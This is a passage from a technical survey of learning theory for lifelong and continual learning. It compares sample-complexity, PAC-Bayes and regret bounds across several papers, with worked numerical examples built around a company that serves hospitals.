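The saving begins after about 32 tasks under the bound of Cao and colleagues. The lower bound for separate learning also applies to their setting, so the saving is real up to constants and logarithms. The break-even point for Balcan and colleagues is also about 1,010 tasks here, but only because ε happens to equal 1/k. At ε = 0.01 it would be about 10,100.

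The noisy comparison is weaker because its figure for separate learning is a loose upper bound. With well-behaved inputs, ordinary least squares reaches an excess risk of ε from about d/ε samples per task, instead of d/ε². Using d/ε raises the break-even at ε = 0.1 from 1,010 to about 11,100 tasks. If ε is at most k/d, which is 0.01 here, the lifelong bound never drops below the number of samples per task that separate least squares needs. Wang and colleagues say that they meant the example to show how the theorem applies, and that specialised techniques might give a sharper bound.

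The memory is also large. In the same example, dk³/ε² is 100 million samples, as many as 1,000 separate learners would use by the d/ε² rule. The learner could therefore store every sample that separate learners would use until shortly before the break-even point. The memory limit matters only for much longer sequences.

### How often the learner refits in practice

Wang and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial classification tasks with d = 10, T = 50 and ε = 0.05. They ran ten trials for each setting and counted the first task as a refit.

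| Features, k | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The number of refits was close to k in every setting except k = 8 with high noise, where the learner seems to have reached the target without finding the whole representation. The small input dimension probably contributed, because an arbitrary eight-dimensional subspace of a ten-dimensional space contains, on average, 80% of the squared length of any task's weight vector. With high noise the weights were also small, so missing the rest of the representation added little error.

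The experiment supports the cap on refits but is too small to show much saving. Wang and colleagues chose smaller sample sizes than the theorem requires. With these sizes, the learner uses about 0.38 million samples for k = 3 and about 3.1 million for k = 8 with low noise. Fifty learners trained from scratch, with sample sizes set by the same formula but with d in place of k, would use 0.60 million.

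Two further experiments used neural networks, for which nobody has a useful bound on Ξ. In each of 50 tasks, the learner had to tell one class of images from five others. On handwritten digits, with 128 shared features, the learner refitted 4.9 times on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a network of more than 11 million parameters, it refitted 8.0 times. Its errors stayed below the targets of 5% and 15%.

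These sequences were fairly easy to cover because each data set has only ten classes and every task involves six of them, so a few refits expose the network to nearly all the classes. In the digit experiment, the tests also used the same pool of training images as the refits, whereas the theorem assumes fresh samples.

### What the learner must know and be able to request

The most unusual premise is that the learner knows κ, the lowest attainable error rate, for every task. Suppose a classifier built on the current features gets 20% of a new hospital's scans wrong. The labels may be unreliable, in which case no features would help, or the features may miss something important. The learner can't use the test to tell these cases apart without knowing κ.

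Wang and colleagues support this premise with a hardness result for linear regression that compares two cases. In the first, the labels are pure noise with variance 1, so the current representation is as good as any. In the second, the labels depend almost entirely on a direction outside the representation, so the lowest attainable risk is 0.01 but the best predictor on the current representation still has a risk of 1. No test can reliably distinguish the two cases with fewer than c√d samples, where c is a constant. A test whose sample size depends only on k and ε therefore can't work for every d.

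But this result is weak for moderate d. When d = 1,000, √d is about 32, while the linear example uses about k/ε² = 1,000 samples for each test. If c is near 1, the hardness result rules out a test of that size only when d exceeds about a million. It therefore does not rule out a method that estimates κ, although Wang and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can adapt to the quality of its representation without knowing κ.

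The learner can use an upper limit on κ instead of its exact value, but the guarantee is weaker. If the company knows only that κ is at most 0.20 at every hospital, the guaranteed risk is at most 0.20 + ε, and the learner might stop at that level even at a hospital where 0.02 was attainable.

The second premise is that all tasks share one input distribution. The bound of twice the number of layers depends on this premise, because using the same layer twice gives the same task only if the inputs have the same distribution. For example, the same diagnostic rule could become a new task when the images come from a new scanner. Balcan and colleagues allow a different input distribution for each task, although all must come from one well-behaved family.

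The model must also be well specified, which means that labels can be noisy but every task must fit the shared representation. If 1% of hospitals need a feature outside that representation, the test could fail at each of them. The number of failures could then grow in proportion to T, and Ξ would no longer cap it. Wang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

The assumption that the learner can request more data may be the hardest to meet in the hospital example. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs about dk²/ε², or ten million, samples from each task that fails the test, which is 100 times as many as the d/ε² rule gives for learning from scratch. An adversary could make the test fail at a hospital with only 50 scans, and the algorithm could not continue.

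The joint refit also requires the learner to store samples. Balcan and colleagues' learner needs to store only directions, and it never changes a stored direction, so its old classifiers keep working. In the 2025 algorithm, a refit changes the representation, so the learner must save the old version to keep using an earlier task's predictor, though it would need only about Ξ versions.

### Assuming that early tasks are diverse

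In *Provable and Efficient Continual Representation Learning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a learner that has a fixed sample of m examples from each task, stores no old data and never tests its representation. It assigns part of a network to each task and then freezes those weights, so it forgets nothing. On later tasks, it can use the frozen features and add new ones.

The guarantee compares this learner with an ideal one that learns the same tasks in the same order with unlimited data. A task's shortfall is the extra risk that results from building the learner's features from finite samples. Li and colleagues assume that, with the best possible additions to the frozen features, a new task's shortfall is at most ε₀ plus the average shortfall of the earlier tasks. They call this assumption sequential task diversity, and it serves the same purpose as the offline diversity condition.

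Their theorem bounds the total excess risk over all T tasks by

(total mismatch) + T²·[ ε₀ + √( (C_layer + C_new)/m ) ],

up to logarithms, where C_new is the complexity of the features that each task may add. The mismatch is the excess risk that even the ideal learner would have, because the features it froze for earlier tasks may not suit later ones.

The factor T² is larger than the assumption requires. If a is the quantity in square brackets, the first task's shortfall is at most a, and each later task's shortfall is at most a plus the average of the earlier shortfalls. The tth task can raise the average by at most a/t, so adding up these increases replaces T² with T·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). For T = 20, the factor falls from 400 to 72, so with a = 0.05 the bound on the average shortfall per task is 0.18 instead of 1.

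Even with this improvement, the theorem doesn't guarantee transfer in an arbitrary order, because nothing limits the mismatch. An adversary could begin with tasks that use one feature and then switch to tasks that need another. Wang and colleagues' learner would then fail its test and request more data, whereas Li and colleagues' learner has only its m samples and the features it can add.

Li and colleagues observed forward transfer in their experiments. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and cut the training data for five of the tasks from 2,500 images each to 250. Networks that had first learned several full-size tasks reached more than 75% accuracy on the small ones, compared with about 68% for networks trained from scratch.

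In another experiment, the tasks' sample sizes ranged from 125 to 2,500. Compared with training from scratch, the small tasks did better when the large ones came first, but the large tasks did worse when the small ones came first, probably because the network had too few free weights left. Li and colleagues recommend learning diverse tasks with plenty of data first, but a company that must take hospitals as they join can't choose that order.

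## Dependent tasks and environments that change

An adversary is a pessimistic model of how hospitals join a company. They may instead join in clusters, because the members of a chain sign up together, or their scanners may change in a regular way over the years. Pentina and Lampert ended their 2014 paper by proposing to relax the requirement that tasks be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws from one environment. Their 2015 paper, *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, relaxes it in two ways. The first theorem keeps the environment fixed but lets tasks depend on one another. The second lets the environment change, as long as the learner's way of adapting works equally well throughout.

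### How many independent tasks are 100 dependent ones worth?

Pentina and Lampert's example of dependent tasks is predicting the outcomes of chess games, where two games with a player in common are related. They describe such relations with a dependency graph, which has one point for each task and an edge between any two tasks that are not independent. They then sort the tasks into groups so that no edge joins two tasks in the same group. (The proof needs the tasks in a group to be jointly independent, which is slightly stronger than independence in pairs.)

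If every task belongs to exactly one group, the chromatic weight w is the number of groups. A task may also be split between groups. Each group then has a weight between 0 and 1, the weights of the groups that contain a given task add up to 1, and w is the sum of all the weights. For example, suppose five hospitals form a ring and each depends only on its two neighbours. At least three groups are needed if no hospital is split, but splitting each hospital equally between two groups gives five groups of two with weight 1/2 each, so w = 2.5.

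Only the first stage of the 2014 proof has to change, the one that goes from the tasks already seen to the environment. Tasks within a group are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each group, and a union bound combines the k groups. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, for every hyperposterior H₁, the transfer risk exceeds the average true risk on the earlier tasks by at most

√(w/T) · [ KL(H₁‖H₀) + 1/8 + ln(2/δ) + ln k ].

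If the tasks are independent, w and k are both 1 and the bound reduces to the 2014 result. Otherwise the rate slows from 1/√T to √(w/T), as if there were only T/w tasks. The second stage is unchanged because the samples are still independent once the tasks are fixed.

Suppose 100 hospitals form ten independent chains of ten, and hospitals in the same chain depend on each other. A group can contain one hospital from each chain, so ten groups are enough, w is 10, and the 100 hospitals count as ten. The table gives the value of the expression when the KL term is zero, for T = 100 and δ = 0.05. The last column uses the best value of a free parameter in the proof.

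| Dependence among 100 hospitals | w | T/w | Constant in the theorem | With the best parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0.381 | 0.136 |
| Each depends only on its neighbours in the sequence | 2 | 50 | 0.637 | 0.209 |
| Ten chains of ten | 10 | 10 | 1.934 | 0.547 |
| Every hospital depends on every other | 100 | 1 | 8.419 | 2.036 |

For the ten chains, the theorem's constant is higher than the 1.206 from treating each chain as a single task. The difference is due to ln k, which can be avoided when the groups are the same size.

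The other nine hospitals in each chain therefore do not reduce the task-level term. A company that chose only one hospital per chain in advance would have T = 10 and w = 1, which gives the same √(w/T). Pentina and Lampert point out that the theorem holds for any subset chosen before the data arrive, though a smaller subset can have a higher training error and loosens the sample-level part of the bound.

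*Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009), the source of the technique, notes that finding the smallest w is NP-hard. However, the smallest w is at least the size of the largest set of mutually dependent tasks, and at most one more than the largest number of tasks that any single task depends on. If every chess player plays ten games, the smallest w is between 10 and 19, so 1,000 games count as between 53 and 100 independent ones.

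### Weak dependence between all tasks

When every task depends on all the others, each group can hold only one task. Then w = T, so √(w/T) is 1 however many tasks the learner has seen. The constant also grows with T, through ln k, so the bound is vacuous.

This can happen even when the dependence is very weak, because the graph shows only whether two tasks are dependent, not how strongly. Suppose each hospital has the same make of scanner as the previous one with probability 0.6, where 0.5 would mean independence. The correlation between hospitals j steps apart is 0.2 to the power j, which is only 0.0003 after five steps but never reaches zero, so the graph contains every possible edge. A market share estimated from 100 such hospitals is about as reliable as one estimated from 67 independent hospitals, but the theorem counts the 100 as one.

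The theory of mixing processes, in which dependence weakens as observations get further apart in time, takes the strength of that dependence into account. The standard method cuts a sequence into nearly independent blocks and uses the number of blocks as the sample size. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) computes this effective sample size from the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (2024) proves PAC-Bayes bounds for stationary processes with short memory. In *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023), the time until observations are nearly independent adds to the sample complexity instead of multiplying it.

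These results are stated for data points rather than tasks. But the first stage of the proof treats each task and its sample as one observation, so the approach should extend to tasks. The learner would have to know how fast the dependence fades, and the process would have to be stationary, which excludes cases such as scanners that improve over the years.

### Learning how to transfer

In Pentina and Lampert's second setting, the distribution of the next task may depend on everything that came before. A prior that suited the early tasks may be useless for later ones, so the learner instead chooses a transfer algorithm A, which takes the samples from the previous and current tasks and returns a posterior for the current task. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, later built a more general theory around learning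 the algorithm itself rather than a prior.

Let R_i(A) be the risk on task i when A has used the samples from tasks i − 1 and i. The central assumption is that every candidate algorithm has a constant R(A) such that

E[ R_i(A) | everything up to task i − 2 ] = R(A), for i = 2, …, T + 1.

The tasks may change by any amount, but A must handle the changes equally well on average. Because this condition includes task T + 1, the guarantee extends to a task that the learner has not seen.

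Now let H₀ and H₁ be distributions over algorithms, the first fixed in advance and the second chosen after T tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every H₁,

R(H₁) ≤ R̂(H₁) + (1/√(T−1) + 1/((T−1)√m)) · KL(H₁‖H₀) + D/√m + c′,

c′ = (1/√(T−1)) · [1/2 + ln(2/δ)] + (1/√m) · [1/8 + ln(2/δ)/(T−1)].

R̂(H₁) is the average empirical risk on tasks 2 to T. D is the average KL divergence between the posterior on each task and a reference distribution, which may be the previous task's posterior.

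The proof must handle overlap between consecutive steps, since the steps from task 1 to task 2 and from task 2 to task 3 both involve task 2. Pentina and Lampert separate the even-numbered steps from the odd-numbered ones, so that no two steps in the same half share a task. Under the constancy condition, each step's deviation from R(A) then has mean zero given the earlier steps in its half, so a version of Hoeffding's argument works without independence. If the condition holds, little is lost compared with independent tasks from a fixed environment. For T = 100, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, c′ is 0.426 instead of 0.387.

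### The rotating classifier

In Pentina and Lampert's illustration, the inputs lie in a plane, and a straight line through the origin separates the two labels. Between one task and the next, the inputs and the line both rotate by 30 degrees. Each candidate algorithm rotates the previous sample by an angle α, then trains a linear support vector machine on the old and new samples together. When α = 30 degrees, the rotated old examples match the new task, so the learner has twice as much data.

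The learner isn't given the correct angle, so it chooses the angle that minimises an approximation of the bound. With ten examples per task and between 2 and 11 tasks to learn from, its average test error on the following task was 14.2%. Learning without transfer gave 15.0%, and always rotating by the correct angle gave 13.5%. The learner thus reduced error by 0.8 percentage points, about half the reduction from always using the correct angle.

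The bound is vacuous here, since c′ alone is 1.48 for 11 tasks. The bound can still help in choosing an angle, because that choice depends only on the terms that vary with the angle.

The constancy condition can also be used to verify forward transfer. One can fix the 30-degree algorithm and the scratch learner in advance, test both on held-out data from every task, and average the differences. If both satisfy the condition, so does the difference between them, and the same even–odd argument limits how far the average can be from the expected gain on the next task. By this argument, about 187,000 tasks would be enough to establish a gain of 0.8 points with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, because this figure allows for differences anywhere between −1 and 1.

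### Sequences that break the condition

Suppose the picture turns 30 degrees anticlockwise between tasks until task 100, and then 30 degrees clockwise. All 99 steps so far fit an anticlockwise turn of 30 degrees, so on the next task the algorithm rotates the old sample the wrong way and leaves it 60 degrees from where it belongs. If the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, a third of the old examples now have the wrong label, even though the change between tasks is no larger than before.

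Random changes of direction show that the condition does not determine whether transfer is useful. If a coin toss decides the direction at every step, the condition holds even though no single angle suits both directions. When the direction instead persists with probability 0.9, the sequence has a pattern worth learning, but the condition fails because the expected risk of a fixed rotation depends on the recent direction.

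Tasks that get harder also violate the condition. If label noise rises from one task to the next, so does the risk of every algorithm, including one that ignores the previous sample. Yet Pentina and Lampert's introduction gives tasks of increasing difficulty as an example of a changing environment.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* called the assumption very restrictive and asked for a relaxed version. Pentina and Lampert replied that the assumption concerns only expected performance, and that changes must be consistent but need not be small. They agreed that allowing small deviations would be worthwhile. A simple relaxed version follows from their proof. If the expected risk given the past always stays within η of R(A), the bound rises by at most 2η.

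Work on distribution drift makes the opposite assumption, that changes are small but otherwise arbitrary. A predictor trained on the latest r samples has an error of roughly 1/√r plus the largest change within that window. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method for choosing a nearly optimal r without knowing the size of the drift. If the distribution moves by 0.001 per step, the best window is about 63 samples and the error is about 0.19, however long the sequence is. Under the constancy condition, by contrast, the task-level term shrinks towards zero as T grows. Joint training on all past data relies on a third assumption, which Lanzillota and colleagues state explicitly, that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones.

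### What the learner has to store

The learner needs only the previous sample to apply an algorithm to a new task. Choosing the algorithm has the same difficulty as the 2014 bound. If the angle can take any value, the learner needs all the old samples to compute R̂(H₁) for a new candidate.

With a fixed list of candidates, the learner can store running totals instead of earlier samples, as it could with a short list of classifier families. For 36 angles, ten degrees apart, it needs two totals per angle, one for the empirical risk and one for the KL divergence from a fixed reference, so it stores 72 numbers and the latest sample. If H₀ gives all the angles equal weight, choosing a single angle adds 0.36 to the bound at T = 100 and m = 1,000. The same method works for the dependent-task theorem if the learner has a short list of possible priors. For priors over the weights of a large network,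 a short list probably wouldn't include a suitable one.

### When the learner chooses its own data

Data sets can be dependent even when the tasks are not. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. In the paper's example, each task is a strain of flu and each action is a treatment for the next patient. The strains are independent draws from an environment. But a learner that did well with one treatment will try it first on later strains, so each data set depends on all the earlier ones, and a dependency graph of the data sets would connect every pair.

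Flynn and colleagues compare each task with what the learner could have expected given all the earlier data, as in the proof for changing environments. Their theorems give a lower limit on the transfer reward, which is the expected average reward over the first m rounds of a new task. Apart from KL terms and logarithms, the gap between this and the estimate from past data is of order

1/√T + 1/√m + c_T.

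The first two terms match the theory for independent data. The third, c_T, measures how much the learner's expected reward depends on the particular data sets it collected. The learner can't compute c_T, so Flynn and colleagues assume it vanishes as T grows.

They also assume that, for every prior, the expected reward never falls from one task to the next. They expect this to hold because the learner keeps improving how it collects data. However, a learner that becomes confident in one treatment stops testing the others. Later data sets could then be less informative than early ones for a prior with no preference among the treatments, and the expected reward for that prior could fall.

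Rarely chosen actions also loosen the bound. If there are ten treatments and 10% of patients are given one at random, a treatment's chance of being chosen can be as low as 1%. In one version of the theorem, this alone adds a penalty of 0.72 with 10,000 patients per task, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The resulting algorithms did better than a baseline that doesn't use bounds, but the settings with the best guarantees did not produce the highest rewards.

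In reinforcement learning, actions also affect which situations the learner meets next. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) handles this dependence through the mixing time and obtains informative guarantees for modern algorithms. In *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent facing a sequence of tasks maintains a distribution over policies, the rules by which it picks its actions. The agent stores N tasks, updates the distribution, empties its memory and starts again. The analysis assumes that each new policy depends on the past only through the previous policy.

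Their theorem compares the expected loss with the training loss, averaged over the T tasks the agent has met. For tasks of H steps with rewards of at most 1, one of the two penalty terms is

2H√N / T^((1−γ)/2),

where γ is any number between 0 and 1. With their recommended memory of N = 25 tasks and γ = 1/4, this is 0.58H after 2,000 tasks, the length of their longest experiments. The largest possible total reward is H, so the guarantee is weak. In the average, each task counts with a policy that the agent learned before meeting it, so the theorem does concern performance on tasks that were new at the time. But it doesn't bound the loss on task T + 1, which would require an assumption linking that task to the earlier ones.

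### Time as an input

*Prospective Learning* (2024) drops the division into tasks and assumes only that the data come from some stochastic process, which may change over time and produce dependent observations. After t observations, the learner returns a sequence of predictors, one for each future moment. Its risk is the expected long-run average of its future losses, given the data so far. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any learner with the same data could achieve.

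In a simple example, the label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. Any fixed prediction is wrong half the time. Predicting 0 at odd times and 1 at even times reduces the error to 20%, but the prediction must then depend on the time. The paper proves that there are processes on which ordinary training, which returns a single predictor for all times, does no better than chance. It proposes using time as an additional input. For a neural network, this means training on images paired with their times instead of on images alone.

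The main theorem covers a finite family of processes and has two conditions. First, the learner works with a growing collection of predictor sequences, and the best of them must approach the Bayes risk. Second, the average loss on past data must become a reliable estimate of the long-run future loss for every sequence in the collection at once. Under these conditions, the learner can get as close to the Bayes risk as we like by choosing the sequence with the lowest past loss from a part of the collection that grows slowly enough. The second condition connects the past to the future, as the task environment did in the earlier theorems. The paper also proves that any countable collection satisfying the first condition can be enlarged step by step so that the second holds too.

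The theorem gives no general rate of convergence, though the paper shows how to calculate the sample complexity for periodic processes. The finite-class bound shows how much the penalty might grow when the classifier varies by month. If the best of 100 classifiers depends on the month and the pattern repeats every year, there are 100¹² possible schedules. With 1,200 independent scans, spread evenly over the months, and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.156, against 0.056 for a single classifier all year round. A schedule is worth using if it lowers the error rate by more than the difference, 0.1. It also provides a classifier for next February before any of that month's scans arrive.

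Converging to the best possible risk does not always mean predicting well. If a label switches between 0 and 1 with probability 0.9 at each step, the next label is easy to guess, but labels in the distant future are no more predictable than a coin toss, so the long-run Bayes risk is 1/2. When the paper instead gives each future step nine tenths of the previous step's weight, the Bayes risk falls to 0.357. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) relates the lowest achievable risk to how much information the past contains about the future.

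In experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, *Prospective Learning* cycled through four tasks, switching tasks every ten steps. The same label meant different things in different tasks, so no fixed predictor could do well. Networks given the time as an input approached the Bayes risk, while three standard methods for online or continual learning did much worse. Those three methods return one predictor for all future times, so the comparison favours the new method.

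In a follow-up, *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) found that results depend heavily on how time is represented in the network's input. Sine and cosine waves worked best for a periodic process and powers of t for a steady trend, but the powers did poorly on the periodic process, so someone has to guess the kind of pattern in advance. A network that saw each sample only once needed nearly ten times as many samples as one that could return to stored data, which converged after about 250. The theorem also concerns a learner that evaluates its candidates on all past data, so in this respect it belongs to the offline setting.

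*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the convergence result to learners whose actions influence the data and states that finite-sample rates remain an open problem.

### Later data as transformations of earlier data

*Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) does give finite-sample bounds, but for a much more specific kind of dependence. The tasks are regression problems with one true predictor f*. The first task's inputs are random, and each later input is a fixed but unknown nonlinear function of the corresponding earlier inputs. Two common benchmarks, which rotate the same images or rearrange their pixels, fit this description. The labels are f*(x) plus noise, so the predictor has to give the right answer for the transformed input.

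Suppose the learner stores n samples from each of T tasks and fits a predictor with d parameters to all of them. With equal weight on each task, and up to constants and logarithms, the average squared distance between its predictions and those of f* is at most

[ ν²·(d + ln(1/δ)) + s ] / (Tn),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ν² is the noise variance and s depends on the spread of the inputs. With d = 1,000, n = 10,000, T = 20 and ν² = 1, the main term is 0.005, compared with 0.1 for a single task.

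The error falls with Tn, even though the inputs contain only as many independent draws as the first task has samples, because the theorem requires n to exceed d by a logarithmic factor. The inputs therefore already suffice to identify f*, and only the noise in the labels remains to be averaged out. This requirement is also the theorem's main restriction, since it rules out networks with more parameters than stored samples per task and makes the memory grow in proportion to T.

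In return, these bounds allow the data distributions to be very far apart. If one task's inputs are another's multiplied by s₀, the bounds depend on s₀ only logarithmically, whereas the distance in Friedman and Meir's bounds on forgetting grows with s₀². A second theorem covers learners that keep their outputs close to those of an earlier model on stored inputs. It is much weaker, because each step back divides a task's weight by four, so a task ten steps back counts about a millionth as much as the current one.

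These theorems all bound a weighted average of the errors on tasks 1 to T, so none of them covers a future task. They don't establish forward transfer even to task T. If the average error over 20 tasks is 0.005, the error could still be zero on the first 19 and 0.1 on the last, which is no better than the bound for training on the last task alone.

The error on task T + 1 can be far larger. Suppose f* is linear and one input coordinate has been tiny in every task so far. A mistake in its weight contributes almost nothing to the average error. If the next transformation multiplies that coordinate by 1,000, it multiplies the squared error from this mistake by a million. To exclude such cases, we could assume that every predictor's error on the next task is at most C times its average error on the earlier ones, which is Hanneke and Kpotufe's condition with a transfer exponent of 1. The bound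 for the next task would then be C times the one above, even without any data from that task.

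## Regret bounds for arbitrary task sequences

The theorems so far apply to future tasks only under assumptions about how those tasks arise. Online learning avoids such assumptions by scoring the learner on the tasks it actually receives and comparing its score with that of an alternative chosen in hindsight. The difference is the learner's regret.

### Regret within a task and across tasks

Suppose February's hospital sends its scans one at a time. For each scan, the learner predicts the diagnosis, then sees the correct label and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. After m scans, the learner's within-task regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single classifier for those scans.

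Alquier, Mai and Pontil (2016), in *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning*, extend this to T tasks. Their learner makes its predictions with a representation g and a prediction layer h on top of it. Its "compound regret" is

The regret is (average loss over all T tasks) − min over g of (1/T) · Σ [ min over h of the average loss of g with h on task t ].

The comparator must use one representation for the whole sequence, but it may pick the best layer for each task after seeing all the labels.

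Regret counts the learner's losses from its first prediction on each task, including the mistakes the learner makes while adapting. Forgetting affects regret only if an old task returns. Regret depends only on losses that have already occurred, with no expected value over future data. It therefore needs no probability model of the sequence, so an adversary may choose both the scans and the order of the hospitals.

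### Reweighting the representations after each task

For a list of M representations, the strategy of Alquier and colleagues works as follows.

1. Before the first task, the learner gives every representation the same weight.

2. At the start of each task, it draws a representation with probability proportional to its weight and runs a within-task algorithm on top of it.

3. At the end of the task, it computes the average loss L_t(g) that the within-task algorithm would have had with each representation g, and multiplies the weight of g by exp(−ηL_t(g)).

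The learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. If the within-task algorithm has a regret of at most β(m) with every representation, the best η gives an expected compound regret of at most

β(m) + √( ln M / 2T ).

The proof tracks the total weight of all the representations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the learner's expected loss on a task is at most η/8 plus 1/η times the fall in the logarithm of the total weight. These falls add up over the T tasks, and the final total weight is at least the weight of the best representation, so the learner's total expected loss exceeds that representation's total loss by at most (ln M)/η + ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln M / T) gives the second term of the bound. The environment theorems applied Hoeffding's inequality to random draws of tasks, whereas this proof applies it to the learner's own draws of a representation, which are random whatever the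 tasks are.

In the earlier example with a million maps, 100 layers and 50 scans per hospital, a within-task algorithm that reweights the layers after each scan has β = 0.215. The second term is 0.759 for 12 hospitals, 0.263 for 100 and 0.026 for 10,000. These values are about 10% lower than the extra penalties for a new hospital in the environment-based bound, but that bound covers the next random hospital. The regret bound covers the average over the hospitals the learner has met, in any order.

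A learner that starts afresh at every hospital, choosing from all 100 million combinations of map and layer, has a regret bound of 0.429. If one map suits every hospital, the lifelong bound drops below this after 150 hospitals. Both are upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that transfer occurs.

With a finite list of maps, the learner stores only M weights and no old scans, but it must run the within-task algorithm once for each map. Linear representations form a continuous set, so Alquier and colleagues draw one by a random search that compares candidates on all the data so far. They call this step the bottleneck of the algorithm. It also means the learner must store all past data again, as in the offline setting.

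### From 1/√m to 1/m

The within-task term can shrink faster if the loss is exp-concave, meaning that exp(−ζ·loss) is a concave function of the prediction for some ζ > 0. Squared loss on a bounded range has this property, but the count of wrong diagnoses does not. With an exp-concave loss and a list of N layers, the learner predicts the weighted average of the layers' outputs, and its regret is at most of order (ln N)/m instead of √((ln N)/m).

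For labels and predictions between 0 and 1, the standard bound for squared loss is 2(ln N)/m. With 100 layers this is 0.184 for 50 examples and 0.009 for 1,000, against 0.215 and 0.048 at the slower rate. (The paper's corollary multiplies by ζ where the standard proof divides by it, which doesn't affect the rate.)

Alquier and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 1/√m rate of Pentina and Lampert, but the latter's theorem allows any bounded loss. The task-level term is still of order 1/√T. With a million maps, it would take about 81,000 tasks to bring that term down to 0.009.

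### When each task's data arrive together

Alquier and colleagues also treat a version in which each hospital sends all its scans at once. The scans are independent draws from that hospital's distribution, which an adversary may choose. The learner draws a representation, fits a layer to the scans and is scored by its true risk. The bound has the same form, with β replaced by four times a limit on the sampling error within a task.

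Their condition requires this limit to hold for every representation at once. For a finite list, that puts ln M back into each hospital's penalty, undivided by T, which removes much of the benefit of sharing. A bound on expected risk avoids this problem because the learner draws its representation before it sees the hospital's scans, so only the choice among the N layers depends on them. The expected average risk then exceeds the comparator's by at most √(ln N / 2m) + √(ln M / 2T), the same as when scans arrive one at a time. Independent sampling within each task is therefore enough to convert a regret bound into a risk bound for the tasks seen so far.

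### Learning where to start

A list of weighted representations is impractical for large neural networks. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, instead carry over a starting point for gradient descent from task to task. Their "task-averaged regret" is the learner's total loss on each task minus the total loss of that task's own best parameter vector, θ_t*, averaged over tasks. This regret generally doesn't vanish as the number of tasks T grows, since each new task still takes some learning.

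For convex losses with slope at most G, gradient descent from a starting point φ with step size η satisfies

regret on task t ≤ ‖θ_t* − φ‖² / (2η) + ηG²m.

If the solution lies within a distance r of the start, the best step size gives Gr√(2m). After each task, the learner moves φ to the average of all the solutions so far. The running average does almost as well as the final average would have done from the beginning, so the task-averaged regret is at most of order

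( D* + D·ln T / (D*T) ) · √m,

where D* is the diameter of the set of solutions and D that of the whole parameter space.

Suppose G = 1, each hospital has 50 scans, and the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1. A scratch learner that starts at the centre has a regret of at most 10 per hospital, or 0.2 per scan. If all the hospitals' solutions lie in a smaller ball of radius 0.1, a learner that starts at that ball's centre has a regret of at most 1 per hospital, or 0.02 per scan. By the same formula, a scratch learner would need 5,000 scans per hospital to reach 0.02 per scan.

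The learner doesn't know where the small ball is, so its regret on the first hospital can still be 10. If it then uses the running average and a step size suited to a radius of 0.1, its average regret per hospital is at most 2.3 over ten hospitals and 1.2 over 100. Starting from the previous hospital's solution instead would give a regret of at most 2 on each hospital after the first. Khodak and colleagues call this method a "strawman" and acknowledge that it is worse only by a constant factor, but in their experiments the running average did much better when samples were small.

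Their lower bound makes it possible to prove forward transfer in the sequential setting, although only for a worst-case task that repeats. In three or more dimensions, an adversary that must keep the solutions in a ball of diameter D* can force a regret of GD*√m/4. For a single task and the full ball, this means that every deterministic scratch learner has regret of at least 3.5 on some task. If that task repeats, the scratch learner has at least that much regret each time, whereas the regret of the learner with the running average is at most 1.2 on average over 100 hospitals. Both learners have the same comparator, so the difference in their regret equals the difference in their loss.

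Khodak and colleagues also checked whether solutions cluster in practice, using 812 tasks in which a linear classifier had to tell which of four Wikipedia pages a sentence came from. With the larger samples, the solutions lay within a radius of 0.32 in a parameter space of radius 1.

*Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) points out that a shared representation doesn't require such clustering. If half the solutions point one way along a line and half the other way, their average is zero, which is a useless starting point, but one feature would still serve every task.

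Duong, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Task Diversity*, bound regret for tasks of this kind without assuming that they are diverse. In each task, the learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only its noisy reward. With m rounds per task and all parameters in a k-dimensional subspace, the total regret is, up to constants and logarithms,

Tk√m + (Tm)^(2/3)·d·k^(1/3) + Td² + mkd.

The standard rate for learning the tasks separately is Td√m. The new bound is lower when m is well above d² and T is well above k√m, so the improvement requires many long tasks.

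### Comparators that move

A single starting point may be a poor choice for a long sequence. A second paper by Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019), first replaces the diameter D* with V, the root-mean-square distance of the solutions from their average. If one hospital in 100 lies at a distance of 1 from the centre and the rest lie within 0.1, V is at most 0.14, so one outlier no longer loosens the guarantee much. The learner also finds a suitable step size as it goes.

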